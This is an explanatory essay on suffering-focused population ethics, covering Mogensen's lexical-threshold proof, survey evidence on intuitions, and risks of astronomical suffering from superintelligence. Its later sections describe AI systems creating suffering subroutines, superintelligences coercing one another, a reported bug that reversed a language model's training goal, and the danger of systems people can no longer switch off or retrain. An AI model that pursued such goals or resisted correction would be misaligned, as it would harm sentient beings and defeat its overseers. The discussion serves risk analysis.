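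Suffering can get a similar priority at large scales even if a view gives it no special weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that people care less and less about adding happy lives to a population that is already large and happy, but don't become indifferent to further misery. According to Vinding, Parfit also held that the badness of extra suffering never declines, and he considered but rejected a declining value for extra happiness. If the value of happiness levelled off at 10,000 units, the Vast future's million units of happiness would be worth at most 10,000, and its 20,000 units of suffering would make it worse than nothing. The value of the Small future would hardly change. Someone with this view could therefore agree with a total utilitarian about nearly every choice on Earth but disagree completely about whether to settle the galaxies.

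The Center asks readers to choose between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Vinding mentions a survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they would not accept even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* reconstructs how someone gets from such a refusal to an ethical theory. On this reasoning, if no later joy could persuade me to undergo the torture, it would be odd to think that the same joy could make up for it when we add up everyone's welfare.

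Others would take the bargain, but even they may hesitate to make it for someone else. Walking barefoot over hot sand can be worth it for a swim in the sea. But a computer that could create conscious moments might use 10% of its capacity to produce the pain of hot sand and 90% to produce the pleasure of swimming. No memory or anticipation would connect the two, so whoever felt the sand would never get the swim. The Center thinks it much less obvious that running this program would be worthwhile. The same worry applies to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of hellish ones. Total utilitarianism implies this conclusion, and according to Vinding, MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to his own favoured view.

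### From mild premises to a lexical threshold

Someone who dislikes these bargains might still expect that *some* amount of bliss would justify them. Mogensen derives the opposite conclusion from principles that sound much more modest. He works with whole lives instead of single experiences. Let T stand for a tortured life, far below zero, and L for a life that is almost but not quite worth living. The proof has five premises:

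- **Completeness:** for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Separability:** adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
- **No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion:** some number m of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives at L.
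- **Bad lives can always outweigh good ones:** whatever good lives one adds to a population, adding enough lives at any given level below zero makes the combined change one for the worse.

The fourth premise denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Tim Mulgan described. According to this conclusion, ten billion people in long, unbroken agony would be better than some vast number of people whose lives are almost worth living. Most readers find that hard to believe, and philosophers including Johan Gustafsson have used it as an objection to total utilitarianism and similar views.

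The first half of the proof reduces m tortured lives to one.

1. Suppose that a single tortured life is not worse than every number of lives at L. By completeness, T is then at least as good as kL, for some number k.
2. Add one tortured life to both sides. By separability, 2T is at least as good as kL + T.
3. Go back to step 1 and add k lives at L to both sides. By separability, T + kL is at least as good as 2kL.
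4. By transitivity, 2T is at least as good as 2kL.
5. Repeat this until there are m tortured lives. Then mT is at least as good as mkL, which contradicts the fourth premise. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and one tortured life is worse than any number of lives at L.

For the second half, let X be the existing population and Y any collection of good lives, no matter how many or how happy.

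6. By the fifth premise, there is some number n for which X is better than X + Y + nL.
7. By step 5, nL is better than T.
8. By separability, X + Y + nL is better than X + Y + T.
9. By transitivity, X is better than X + Y + T.

So adding nobody would be better than adding a single tortured life together with any number of blissful ones, which is the lexical threshold view. The number n in step 6 depends on how good the lives in Y are, and it may be astronomically large. But step 5 holds for every number, so making Y larger or happier never changes this conclusion.

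### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He wants to know what someone who rejects it has to give up.

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of abandoning transitivity. Giving up separability brings back Parfit's Egyptology problem. Completeness is easier to doubt, because one population might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another. But incomplete preferences have their own problems, and the literature Mogensen cites on them includes Gustafsson's work on money pumps. Suppose someone can't rank A against B, or B against A−, a slightly worse version of A. She may swap A for B and later B for A−, ending up with something she considers worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by refusing the second swap because she made the first, even though she doesn't prefer B to A−.

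Giving up completeness makes little difference anyway. The second half of the proof still works with m tortured lives in place of one, so no amount of bliss can make up for m such lives. By Mulgan's figure, m would be ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, and ten billion would be one in every 10¹⁸ of them.

Total utilitarians reject the fourth premise. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a life at L is worth −1, then 1,001 lives at L are worse than one tortured life. Total utilitarians therefore have to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers say they don't find repugnant. Mogensen also considers a compromise, which is to call the two populations incomparable. This requires giving up completeness as well, and it would still be the case that if enough tortured lives were added, no number of added blissful lives would make the outcome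 at least as good as before.

Rejecting the fifth premise means that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lives slightly worse than nothing. Lexical total utilitarianism makes this precise by giving each life a pair of numbers. The first measures how the life goes in deep matters such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial pleasures and pains. The theory adds up each number across all lives and ranks outcomes by the first total, using the second only to break ties. A rich human life at (1, 5) and a trillion lives at (0, −1) sum to (1, 5 − 10¹²), which ranks above (0, 0). If a tortured life scores −1 on the first number, two rich lives outweigh it.

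This choice affects how we judge the present world. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants alive at any one time and nearly nine billion chickens raised for meat in the United States in 2007. If many animal lives are slightly worse than nothing, the fifth premise allows them together to outweigh everything good in human life. Without that premise, the best human lives could still make the world good overall, but a single sufficiently meaningful life would also justify creating any number of mildly miserable animals.

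Vinding defends the conclusion in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. Mogensen thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to favour extinction. Vinding answers that ranking good and terrible lives doesn't settle how bad killing is, or what humanity could do to reduce suffering. He also objects that Mogensen repeatedly calls the implications of accepting the lexical threshold view disturbing but doesn't use that word for the implications of rejecting it. That objection seems partly fair, although Mogensen acknowledges how repugnant many people find Mulgan's case.

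### The child in Omelas

Defenders of lexical thresholds often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return.

Readers who sympathise with those who walk away from Omelas might seem to believe that no amount of joy can make up for the child's suffering. Mogensen doubts that they believe this, since walking away does nothing for the child. He thinks they are responding to the wrong done to her and to the complicity of people who benefit. Someone can believe that nobody may use an innocent child this way without holding any view about how to add up welfare. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's joy doesn't come from her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy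 that joy. In this case, he no longer feels that she must be rescued. Mayerfeld, considering a similar story by William James, says that his own intuition survives even when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness.

Vinding objects to this test because destroying a city is bad in ways that have nothing to do with whether happy lives outweigh miserable ones. He thinks it would be fairer to start from an empty world and ask whether to create the city and the child together. This is closer to what the proof is about, although the thought of creating the child may bring back the sense of wrongdoing that Mogensen wanted to remove. Vinding also says that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst possible suffering, so a threshold could lie well beyond it. That protects the view from Mogensen's intuition, but it also means that the happiness of Omelas could outweigh the child's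 misery.

### Bargains that everyone would accept

Ord objects that weighted views count some bargains as bad even though they leave everyone better off. Suppose two people each accept one unit of pain for two units of pleasure. If suffering has three times the weight of happiness, the outcome scores 4 − 6, or −2, though both people judge that they have gained. Under strict negative utilitarianism, such a bargain is bad even if the pain is a pinprick and the pleasure lasts for years. Ord finds it hard to see how concern for people could lead to a theory that ranks an outcome higher when it is worse for everyone.

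One reply, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that no moment in a person's life gives a neutral view of whether her happiness made up for her suffering. In the middle of torture she would probably withdraw her consent, but years later, in bliss, she might say it had been worth it. Another week of torture might change her mind again. This argument is persuasive for torture but much less so for a pinprick, because people still accept a pinprick while they feel it.

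A better reply is to apply the extra weight to whole lives instead of experiences, as Mogensen's version of the lexical threshold view does. If later pleasure makes up for an earlier pain, the person's lifetime welfare doesn't fall, so the view gives no reason to object to the pain.

The problem returns when people take risks. Suppose a million people each accept a one-in-a-million chance of a tortured life in return for much better prospects. On average, one of them will end up with the tortured life, and on this view no benefit to the rest can make up for that. Defenders of the view must either override what all million people want for themselves or explain why a risk that each may take alone becomes unacceptable when everyone takes it.

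### Sharp thresholds and tiny risks

Imagine a scale of a thousand pains from a pinprick to the worst agony, each only just noticeably worse than the one before. It seems better for one person to feel pain number 700 than for a million people to feel pain number 699 for equally long. If that holds at every step, then by transitivity it is better for one person to suffer the worst agony than for some enormous number of people to suffer a pinprick. On a lexical threshold view, one of these steps must fail, because somewhere on the scale one person feeling a given pain is worse than any number of people feeling the slightly milder pain just below it.

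Some defenders think there is a real break in the scale of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Orwell's remark that for everyone there is something unendurable, a point at which people will give up anything to make it stop. A slightly hotter fire might push someone past that point. But opponents can measure the steps between pains by how they feel instead of by temperature, so defenders need a jump in the experience itself. Comparisons with physics don't settle the question. A participant in the online discussion of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* notes that water and ice have different properties, but we can still compare their mass and temperature.

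Another participant in that discussion refuses to add suffering across people, because it exists only in a particular conscious subject and small irritations in different minds never combine into a large pain. That blocks the argument as stated, but the argument can also be made within a single life by trading intensity against duration. Someone who rejects that version would have to hold that a minute of pain 700 is worse than any number of years of pain 699.

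People who find all this implausible can still give suffering overwhelming practical priority. They might believe that it takes trillions of years of bliss to make up for one second of the worst pain. This weighted view has an extreme but finite exchange rate and needs no sharp threshold.

Tiny risks pose a bigger problem for lexical views than for weighted ones. The participant who made the point about ice also asks whether one should accept ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If excruciating pain has lexical priority and every chance of it counts, one should. Since almost any action slightly changes the chance of excruciating pain somewhere, ordinary happiness would affect a decision only when the risks were exactly equal.

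A person can consistently refuse such gambles. Her ranking of options can be complete and transitive even if she accepts no chance of torture for any prize. But she violates continuity, another principle of expected utility theory, which requires that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome be worth taking for a sufficiently better alternative. Critics object that nobody could live this way. Philosophers have tried to adapt lexical theories to risk, for example by ignoring very small probabilities, but this brings back the problem that ignored risks add up.

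People's everyday choices provide some evidence about how they weigh suffering against happiness. A commenter on Vinding's critique points out that people take the most dangerous jobs, and estimates that these workers may have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of unbearable pain each year, or roughly 0.4% over twenty years. Another commenter replies that people do impose such risks on others for enjoyment, but that this doesn't show they should, just as the popularity of eating chicken doesn't justify it.

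Both objections also apply to the fourth premise of Mogensen's proof, because under that premise enough tortured lives are already worse than any number of mildly bad ones, so Mogensen sets the objections aside. Someone who finds them convincing should probably accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and reject that premise, which the proof needs.

### What people say when asked

Many of these arguments rely on claims about what most people find intuitive. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested such claims in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The studies most relevant to weighing happiness against suffering used online samples of Americans.

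| Study | Participants | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 474 | What share must be extremely happy, with the rest feeling as if under torture, for a world to be better than none? | 76% of people, or 75% of everyone's time |
| 1c | 278 | The same, with mild feelings of exactly equal intensity | 62% of people, or 60% of everyone's time |
| 2a | 157 | Does one more person improve a world of a million neutral people? (1 = much worse, 4 = no change, 7 = much better) | Happy person 5.06, unhappy person 3.08 |
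| 2b | 369 | The same for an empty world and a world of ten billion | Empty: 5.64 and 2.38. Full: 4.74 and 3.14 |

Study 1a suggests that people want about three times as much happiness as suffering, but this may be because torture is more intense than falling in love, the example of extreme happiness. Study 1c tried to rule out that explanation by requiring participants to accept that an hour of the happiness and an hour of the suffering would cancel out for anyone who felt both. On average, they still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. Many of them therefore made the judgement that Ord objects to, refusing to call a life good when the person living it would. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a total utilitarian would.

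Study 2b found no asymmetry. Adding a happy person to an empty world moved the rating 1.64 points above the midpoint, and adding an unhappy person moved it 1.62 points below. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to count for more in the earlier Study 2a, and were surprised when it didn't. These results contradict the claim that people are generally neutral about creating happy lives. They also seem at odds with Study 1c, and the researchers suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from a population as a whole.

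An asymmetry appeared again with larger numbers. In Study 3a, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed tenfold in size. They preferred 10,000 blissful people to 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. When the civilisations were miserable, they favoured the smaller one more strongly as the numbers rose. This fits the idea that happiness has diminishing value, but several participants mentioned overcrowding, which the instructions had ruled out.

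Study 1b, with 356 participants, gives the best reason not to read these answers as exact moral weights. Its scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. Taking the scale at face value, one can calculate how much weight suffering would need for each average answer to be the break-even point.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Implied weight on suffering |
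|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 1.8 |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | about 160 |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | about 0.05 |

No single weight fits these answers. In the last row, participants on average accepted a world where 18% of people endure the worst suffering imaginable and the rest feel only slightly better than neutral. Accepting that world would require giving suffering far *less* weight than a total utilitarian does. Most participants were probably not multiplying intensity by the number of people.

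The results also depended heavily on the wording. In one pilot, researchers asked 172 participants how many generally happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it, if it also contained ten people who generally suffer. Vinding reports that the median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. In another pilot, with 101 participants, creating a happy person scored 4.4 on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral, while creating an unhappy person scored 1.4. In a comment on Vinding's critique, one of the study's authors attributes that result largely to a description involving a magical machine or a button, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single study. Pushing a button makes the participant responsible for the suffering, much as the citizens of Omelas are, so a high ratio may reflect reluctance to cause harm as well as a judgement about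 which world is better.

Reflection can also change people's answers. In Study 3d, participants compared a world of a thousand people at −100 with a world that had another thousand people at −90. They tended to prefer the second, apparently because its average was higher, even though it had a thousand more people in near-maximal misery. But when Caviola and colleagues asked directly whether it is good to add unhappy people who suffer less than the average, participants generally said it was bad. A majority preference is poor evidence for a moral principle if the same people reject that principle when it is stated. Across the study as a whole, prompting people to think carefully also moved their answers towards judging worlds by total welfare.

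The surveys count against any claim that common sense clearly supports strict negative utilitarianism, an even balance of happiness and suffering, or indifference to new happy lives. They can't show which view is correct, partly because evolution may explain why people give suffering extra weight. An animal that fails to avoid a deadly injury loses more than one that misses a meal, so natural selection may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. If so, a total utilitarian already has reason to focus on extreme suffering in animals and people, but no reason to expect the same imbalance in minds that evolution did not produce.

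## Whether advanced intelligence would reduce suffering or multiply it

Engineers who design minds could make them less or more prone to suffering than evolution made animals. They could also create far more minds than evolution has. Superintelligence might therefore end most of the suffering on Earth, but it might also spread suffering to places that have never had any. People who agree about how bad suffering is still disagree about which outcome is more likely.

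Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define s-risks as risks of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. They describe three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives at some point outnumber those with mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the mostly unhappy lives outnumber the mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

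A total utilitarian might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with even more happiness, or a period of net suffering if better times followed. Sotala and Gloor think such a person would always want to avoid pan-generational net suffering. That is true under their simplified scoring, which counts every mostly happy life as +1 and every mostly unhappy life as −1. But if 60% of people were slightly unhappy and the rest ecstatic, total happiness could still exceed total suffering.

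An s-risk doesn't have to make the future bad overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. The same proportion of today's world population would be less than one person. Yet the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone now alive by about a million billion to one.

### Relief on Earth and elsewhere

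People do not want most of the suffering they cause. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's phrase that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers confine animals because it makes meat cheap. Meat grown from cells could end the practice if it became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. A more capable civilisation could also vaccinate wild animals or limit their numbers with contraceptives.

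Pearce extends this hope to other planets. If animals there suffer from hunger and predators as they do here, only a technologically advanced species could help them, and he calls the expeditions it might send "cosmic rescue missions". Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote him in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* as saying that a negative utilitarian shouldn't simply welcome human extinction, because only humans or their superintelligent successors could phase out the cruelties of the rest of the living world.

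The idea is older than Pearce. In the 1920s Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocketry, claimed that advanced beings had already rid most of the cosmos of suffering, largely by replacing the beings who suffer. *The Monism of the Universe* describes them spreading from planet to planet, painlessly ending primitive life and replacing it with their own kind, while leaving a few worlds such as Earth to develop unaided. Tsiolkovsky had no observations to support this.

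In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) likes the idea of rescue missions to relieve suffering on other planets but doubts that they would reduce suffering overall. Nobody has found life elsewhere, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not pay for the trip unless they could mine the planet.

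Even if every reachable planet held suffering animals and humanity was committed to helping them, Tomasik would expect settlement to increase total suffering, because life on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's energy. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose a civilisation used all of the Sun's light to run digital minds, and each unit of light produced only a millionth as much suffering as it does in nature. Total suffering would still be about two thousand times Earth's. Rescue missions could make up for this only if the civilisation kept the suffering of its own minds extremely close to zero.

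Superintelligence might also prevent suffering that competition would otherwise cause. Bostrom points out that nobody knows whether happy minds are always the most productive. If anxious digital workers got more done, companies that used them would outcompete the rest, even if every owner preferred happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated human brains to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor note that this depends on the profitable arrangement also happening to be pleasant.

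A superintelligence could stop such a race if it became a singleton, a single agency that makes the decisions at the highest level. Sotala and Gloor think this is the main way it could prevent suffering. But a singleton with the wrong values would have no rival to restrain it.

### Suffering as a by-product

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, agential ones are deliberate, and natural ones arise without anyone's intervention.

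Factory farming is the clearest precedent for an incidental s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, though hardly anyone wanted those animals to suffer. A superintelligence might likewise make its own workers suffer without wanting to. Pain is so widespread among evolved animals that it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour, so a superintelligence might build it into robots and programs. Tomasik calls such programs suffering subroutines. Humans feel for one another partly because their ancestors had to cooperate, but a superintelligence without rivals or partners might not need empathy.

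These workers might not have happiness to offset their suffering. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. Sotala and Gloor infer that a superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear but little use for joy.

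The scale of the problem depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If any program that learns from penalties can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence would create enormous amounts of suffering. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger thinks, the same superintelligence might create very little. Nobody knows which is right, and forecasting technology or politics will not settle it. It is also uncertain, for the same reason, whether detailed simulations run for research would contain suffering.

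Humans might also spread wild animals by making other planets habitable or by sending microbes from which life could evolve. Some people consider this a duty. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote that failing to carry life to the stars would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". But evolution on each new planet might repeat Earth's history of disease, predation and early death. Tomasik also says it would be easier to send capsules of microbes than machines able to look after whatever evolved from them. He thinks simulated animals may be the bigger concern, because making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years and he expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred.

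Natural s-risks would arise if animals were already suffering on many planets and nobody helped them. Future people might not help because they don't care, have other priorities or fear making things worse. Better forecasting would reduce that fear, but the ability to reach other planets would also let people add to the suffering there. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks it safer to make future people more willing to help, in case they settle space, than to encourage them to settle it in order to help.

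### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Few people want to cause suffering, but advanced technology would let those who do cause much more of it. A government could keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, and players could fill a virtual world with conscious opponents who exist only to be hurt. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually inclined to seek power and good at getting it. A desire for retribution is far more common than sadism and may be harder to get rid of.

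Sotala and Gloor also consider a superintelligence whose makers tell it to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy of their own, with no rules about what happens there. Ord estimates that some 20 billion galaxies are reachable, enough for each person to have two. If one person in a million used theirs for cruelty, that would be about 16,000 galaxies. A small share of bad intentions is enough for an s-risk, even when good intentions are far more common.

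An agent that doesn't care about suffering could also create miserable minds, or threaten to, in order to extract concessions from an agent that does. Sotala and Gloor warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's backup goal in a world with several superintelligences, because its rivals could then coerce it this way. Carrying out such a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, which gives them a reason to reach an agreement, though people have the same reason and still fight wars.

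### The near miss

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips might create subroutines that suffer in its factories, but it would have no reason to maximise suffering. An AI with almost the right goal could be more dangerous, because its goal concerns what matters most to people. Bostrom calls this flawed realisation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk calls it a near miss.

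Suppose an AI maximised an accurate measure of how good an outcome is by human standards. It would create the best possible future, but if a programming error put a minus sign in front of that measure, it would create the worst. The same error in an AI designed to maximise the number of paperclips would only make it destroy paperclips.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a bug has already reversed a language model's training goal. Researchers at OpenAI meant to train the model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but the bug made it produce as many of them as it could. The stakes were low because the model could not resist correction. A reversed goal would be catastrophic only in a system that people could no longer switch off or retrain.

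Subtler errors could have similar effects. An AI might care about conscious minds but have a false theory of happiness, and so fill the universe with misery that it mistook for joy. It might also learn human values too literally. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought it more important to prevent than pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight could produce a world that resembled utopia in many ways but contained a great deal of suffering.

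The danger of a near miss may therefore be greatest when alignment work has almost succeeded. For this and other reasons, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that such work reliably reduces s-risks. Sotala and Gloor, by contrast, recommend general alignment research because most human values oppose suffering and an aligned superintelligence could restrain other superintelligences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. If its goal were reversed, the AI would then not aim for the worst outcomes, because it would lack the information to identify them. But nobody could ask this AI to maximise those values either. A total utilitarian would lose a great deal by giving up that possibility, while someone who gives suffering much more weight might gladly accept the exchange.

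### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. He based this figure on personal judgment rather than a model, and he revised the essay several times up to 2019 without claiming more precision. He leaves out happiness and every other positive value, as well as the effects of any bargains between supporters and opponents of settlement.

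The estimate therefore doesn't mean the future is 70% likely to be bad. A total utilitarian could raise it to 99% and still favour settlement, because a much larger population will usually contain more suffering even if its members are much happier. For an absolute negative utilitarian, the size of the effect matters as well as the probability. A 30% chance of preventing a vast amount of suffering could be worth a 70% chance of causing a smaller amount. But Tomasik's argument about energy suggests that the amount caused would be the larger one, since a civilisation could create far more suffering than it is likely to find.

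### What future people would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that, on many moral views, reducing the risk of human extinction does more good than harm in expectation. For most of their argument, they add up happiness and suffering as a total utilitarian would. One critic rejects this starting point because it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and also disputes many of their factual claims.

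Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine humanity as it is now spreading through space with its farm animals and wildlife. They judge that human lives are good on average, that farmed animals' lives are probably bad, and that wild animals' lives are very uncertain but may be bad. In their model, total welfare is positive if beings are weighted by their number of neurons, and negative if they are weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person under the first weighting and a thousandth under the second. They rightly don't rely on this calculation, because its answer depends on which weighting is used.

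Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. The aims of future people or machines could match what we would want after careful reflection, oppose it, or concern things we don't care about. Direct opposition seems unlikely, since even a paperclip maximiser doesn't dislike flourishing life. They therefore expect most deliberate efforts to be good or neutral, and harm to be mainly a side effect. They acknowledge that side effects can outweigh good intentions, as in factory farming, but they expect even a little concern for digital workers to prevent most of the suffering.

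The critic is less confident about that concern. Someone in 1921 who predicted steady moral progress would not have foreseen how much suffering farming was about to cause, and digital minds may attract even less sympathy than animals. The values that spread most successfully may be those that favour creating more life. A civilisation could sincerely believe that creating vast populations was kind, even if some of their members suffered terribly. Someone who thinks that nothing can outweigh torture would still consider that future terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that their argument is weaker for people with unusual values.

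### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

A civilisation might spend some of its resources on minds that do nothing except feel as good as possible. The extreme case would be hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most happiness per unit of resources. Sadists or extortionists might instead build minds that suffer as much as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such minds could easily account for most of the total happiness and suffering, because working minds spend little of their energy on intense experience. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that produces conscious experience, and a still smaller part produces intense experience.

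Carl Shulman asked in a 2012 essay, which Sotala and Gloor summarise, whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Suppose a civilisation devotes r times as many resources to minds designed for bliss as to minds designed for agony, and a unit of resources can produce k times as much suffering as happiness. If these minds account for nearly all future welfare, the ratio of happiness to suffering is r/k. When r is 40, the ratio is 40 if k is 1, 4 if k is 10, and 0.4 if k is 100. In the last case, suffering predominates even though nearly all the resources went to bliss.

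Evolution may have made animals' pains more intense than their pleasures partly because injuries can be fatal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit Shulman with other reasons. Animals escape from pain as quickly as they can, so it has to be intense to teach them as much as a longer pleasure would. They also get bored or full, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. A designer could leave out these limits, so it is reasonable to guess that equally intense pleasure and pain would take the same resources to produce in designed minds, though nobody has built one.

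If happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce, even a slight preference for happiness would lead to more designed bliss than agony, making a future with more suffering than happiness less likely. Sotala and Gloor add, however, that a singleton without compassion could prevent anyone from creating optimised happiness, and that the ability to build minds for agony makes an *astronomical* amount of suffering more likely, whether or not happiness outweighs it.

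The critic also doubts that bliss is enough for a good future. Many people wouldn't want to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, because they also want real friends and achievements. They would see little value in a galaxy of hedonium but would still find a galaxy of agony terrible. If a good life requires many things and a bad one requires only pain, the same resources will usually produce more bad than good. This objection is serious for anyone who holds such a view of welfare, but it doesn't apply to hedonists.

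### If humans died out

Some people favour survival because later generations will know more and could decide not to settle space if it turned out to be a mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this adds only a little value. One of their invented examples has four equally likely cases. Indifferent rulers would produce −100 on a view focused on suffering and −5 on a more balanced view, while good rulers would produce −10 and 100. The average is −3.75. If good rulers stopped whenever the suffering-focused view was correct, the −10 would become 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. The −100 would remain because indifferent rulers wouldn't want to stop.

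Even if humans went extinct, another civilisation could settle the universe. Suppose the probability of this is p, and such settlement would cause x times as much suffering as settlement from Earth. Someone who cares only about suffering should then prefer settlement from Earth if x × p is greater than 1.

In Tomasik's example, humane settlers cause half as much suffering as aliens would, so x is 2 and p must be above 50%. But a rogue AI or ruthless competition might displace the humane settlers. If the chance of this is 50% and the result is as bad as alien settlement, x falls to 4/3 and p must be above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens. The critic adds that latecomers could reach less of the universe, so they would have less opportunity to cause harm.

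Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimate the value of cosmic rescue missions for someone who cares only about suffering. They guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things that matter morally, and that if it does, altruists would spend 25% of their resources relieving existing harms. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on good aims as on malicious ones. On these guesses, about 5% of the relevant resources would go to relieving suffering and 2.5% to creating it. The critic accepts the other numbers but thinks the ratio of good to malicious spending should be at most 10.

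| Good spending ÷ malicious spending | Suffering relieved | Suffering created |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 10% |

The answer changes at a ratio of 21, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish 40 from 10. A more basic problem is that the estimate counts only suffering that agents create on purpose, leaving out suffering subroutines, spreading wildlife and every other by-product. Including these would raise the break-even ratio, perhaps by a lot. Rescue missions give a suffering-focused person some reason to value human survival, but this calculation doesn't show that the reason is strong enough.

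Efforts to prevent extinction, such as work against pandemics or nuclear war, also help prevent smaller catastrophes. Survivors of such a catastrophe might develop AI in an arms race or with harsher values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. The critic agrees that cooperation and stability are valuable, but replies that people who want them can promote them directly. Someone pessimistic about space settlement might also see a benefit in anything that delays it.

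Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that targeted work to prevent extinction from causes other than AI looks neutral or unexciting, with high uncertainty, even on the most sceptical view they can construct. The critic doesn't recommend trying to cause extinction, and warns that violence or disruption would discredit concern for suffering and might cause the kinds of catastrophe that make the future worse.

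### The break-even weight

On a weighted view, a future's break-even weight is H divided by S, which is 50 for the Vast future and 100 for the Small one. Whether a future is good therefore depends on the factual ratio of H to S and on a moral judgement about how much weight to give suffering. Someone who rejects the Vast future because they give suffering a weight of 60 would accept it if it contained 10,000 units of suffering instead of 20,000.

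The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same rule to extinction. Reducing the risk is good by someone's values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the rate at which they would trade one for the other. One participant in this debate guesses that the break-even rate is very roughly 100 to 1, while others, according to the Center, have put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. The Center considers the second figure far too high because so many unforeseen things could go wrong.

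The expected ratio can be high even if most futures are bad. Suppose there is a small chance of an excellent future and a large chance of a poor one:

| Future | Chance | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Poor | 90% | 10 | 20 |
| Expected total | | 1,009 | 19 |

Suffering has a 90% chance of exceeding happiness in this civilisation, but expected happiness (1,009) is about 53 times expected suffering (19). A total utilitarian should therefore want the civilisation to survive, but someone who gives suffering 60 times the weight of happiness should not, because the expected value is then 1,009 − 60 × 19, or −131. On a lexical threshold view, if some of the expected suffering lies beyond the threshold, no ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough to justify wanting the civilisation to survive.

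### Quality before existence

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Whether a view fits this definition depends partly on facts, so a total utilitarian who expected the future to contain mostly suffering would also have a downside-focused view. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. It argues that people who give suffering priority should try to remove the worst outcomes from the lottery instead of buying more tickets.

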